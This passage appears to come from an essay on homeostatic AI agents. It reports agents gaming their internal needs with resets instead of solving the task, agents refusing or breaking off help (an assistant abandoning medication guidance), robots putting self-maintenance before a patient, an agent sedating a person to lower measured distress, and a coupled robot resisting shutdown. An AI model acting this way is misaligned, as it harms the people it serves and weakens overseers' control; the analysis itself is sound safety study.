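The agents chose almost at random, and when their needs grew slowly, they used the reset less often than a random agent would, so they did not come to rely on it excessively. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one episode in six. One plausible reason is that an occasional reset kept their needs so low that relief no longer guided them towards the door.

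A penalty of 0.01 for each reset raised the number of successful runs only from 1 to 3 out of 20, but a penalty of 0.1 raised it to all 20. Designers can therefore fix the problem easily if they know which action to penalize. If the survey robot finds an unforeseen way to fool its gauge, it can use it without a penalty. The experiment covers one learning algorithm in two small worlds. The best strategy in both was to solve the task, so a better learning algorithm might have found it.

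### Excessive caution and self-maintenance

Candia-Rivera's list also includes excessive caution. If uncertainty or predicted risk is too aversive, an agent may refuse to act, keep deferring decisions or break off harmless interactions. The survey robot's threat forecast was 0.23 if it stayed parked overnight and 0.82 if it drove to another site first, so a limit of 0.2 would rule out both plans and leave it no permitted action.

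Refusing can also be unsafe. Candia-Rivera describes an assistant that guides people with dementia through daily tasks. It uses slow, repeated or mistaken responses to estimate how confused the user is. When it predicts that the interaction will break down, it simplifies, slows or postpones the task. This is sensible for laying the table, but if the task is taking medicine, the assistant might stop helping just when the person most needs it. It might also learn to ask fewer questions, because it would then observe fewer mistakes and estimate that the user was less confused.

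In the remaining case on the list, self-maintenance competes with the user's task. An agent may avoid strenuous work or end an interaction early to protect its own stability. For example, a robot that lifts patients might stop halfway because its motors are getting warm. No fixed weight on self-maintenance suits every situation. The survey robot should give up a photograph to save a motor, but a robot holding a patient should put the patient down safely even if this ruins a motor.

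### Rules around the internal variables

Candia-Rivera proposes four safeguards:

1. Safety rules, ethical guidelines and task specifications constrain the internal variables.
2. Designers bound or dampen the internal drives so that they can't run away.
3. The variables that monitor the agent are kept separate from the policy that chooses its actions.
4. People audit the agent for signs that it is exploiting its internal signals.

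A bound on the reward is not enough by itself, since Metoyer's agents had one and still failed. Candia-Rivera's safeguard of keeping internal signals from becoming direct reward targets conflicts with other parts of his review. He describes interoceptive learning as making internal state estimates "a primary reward signal", and he subtracts a homeostatic cost from the agent's reward. An agent that learns from this reward is already optimising its internal signals. To follow the safeguard, designers would have to use internal variables only to limit or adjust what the agent does.

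The external rules are also hard to reconcile with Candia-Rivera's complaint about externally specified objectives. Under his safeguards, internal signals inform decisions "without competing with externally defined objectives". Taken literally, this would prevent the survey robot from ever interrupting its survey to charge. A workable version would rank safety rules first, the robot's viability limits second and its survey third.

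This ranking limits the robot's independence less than it might seem to. The robot could still reprioritise its goals and form new subgoals, such as finding a slope where the dust slides off its panels. It couldn't revise the rules, but existing agents can't revise their most basic standards anyway.

The independence matters more when the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee the situation. A rule against steep slopes would also forbid the remedy for the dust. Candia-Rivera wants agents to adjust their goals and strategies only within predefined boundaries, with fail-safe policies, so the robot would have to stop and wait. It could ask an engineer to lift the rule, if it could reach one. People would stay in control, but the engineer would have to solve part of the problem that the robot's internal variables were supposed to help solve.

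### An agent that shares its partner's needs

Designers could make someone else's condition one of an agent's own needs, instead of adding rules to limit how it pursues them. Yoshida and Man did this in their food-sharing experiment, where only a shared drive made the agent help reliably. They then tested the approach in two environments where helping takes more work.

One environment is a row of five positions, with the partner trapped at one end and the food at the other. To help, the agent has to fetch the food, carry it across and hand it over instead of eating it. The other environment is an open field where both agents can move and find food. At each step, each agent has a small chance of an accident that leaves it unable to move until the other feeds it. In both environments, agents learned to help when their drives were coupled. They did not learn to help when each pursued only its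 own homeostasis, even if it could observe its partner's energy. This held in the field even though each agent might later need rescuing itself.

In these tests, the simulation gave the agent its partner's exact energy level. Yoshida and Man also made the agent infer it. Each agent's energy produces an "expression", a set of five numbers that the other can see. The agent learns to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applies what it has learned to its partner. These are the average numbers of steps for which both agents survived in the row of five positions, where a range covers two ways of presenting the expression:

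| Condition | Trained to read expressions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Observes its partner | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Shares its partner's drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Does both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

Even agents with an untrained, random reading of their partner's expression kept the partner alive much longer if they shared its drive. These results varied widely, with margins of about 800 steps either way. Yoshida and Man did not expect the results and suggest that they may be related to energy being a continuous quantity.

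The method of reading expressions works because both agents express their energy in exactly the same way. People don't express pain the way a robot expresses its battery level, so a robot can't learn to recognize a person's pain from its own battery level.

The weighting also favours the agent, because its partner's drive counts half as much as its own. Suppose the agent has an energy deficit of 0.6, its partner has one of 0.8, and a portion of food reduces either by 0.1. If reward is measured by the fall in the squared deficit, the agent receives 0.11 for eating the food and 0.075 for giving it away. It therefore eats, although its partner is hungrier. Its designers could raise the weight, but they would have to decide how much a person's needs should count relative to a machine's.

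People also have more than one need, and no designer knows all their set points. For example, someone fasting before an operation would not want the surplus food that some agents gave away in the food-sharing experiment. An agent that infers distress from a person's face could also lower its estimate of that distress by sedating the person, much as Metoyer's agents reset their needs without opening the door.

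The experiments also did not test whether a coupled agent accepts correction. Coupling could make it less likely to do so. For example, a robot that feeds someone has a reason to resist shutdown if it predicts that the person will go hungry without it.
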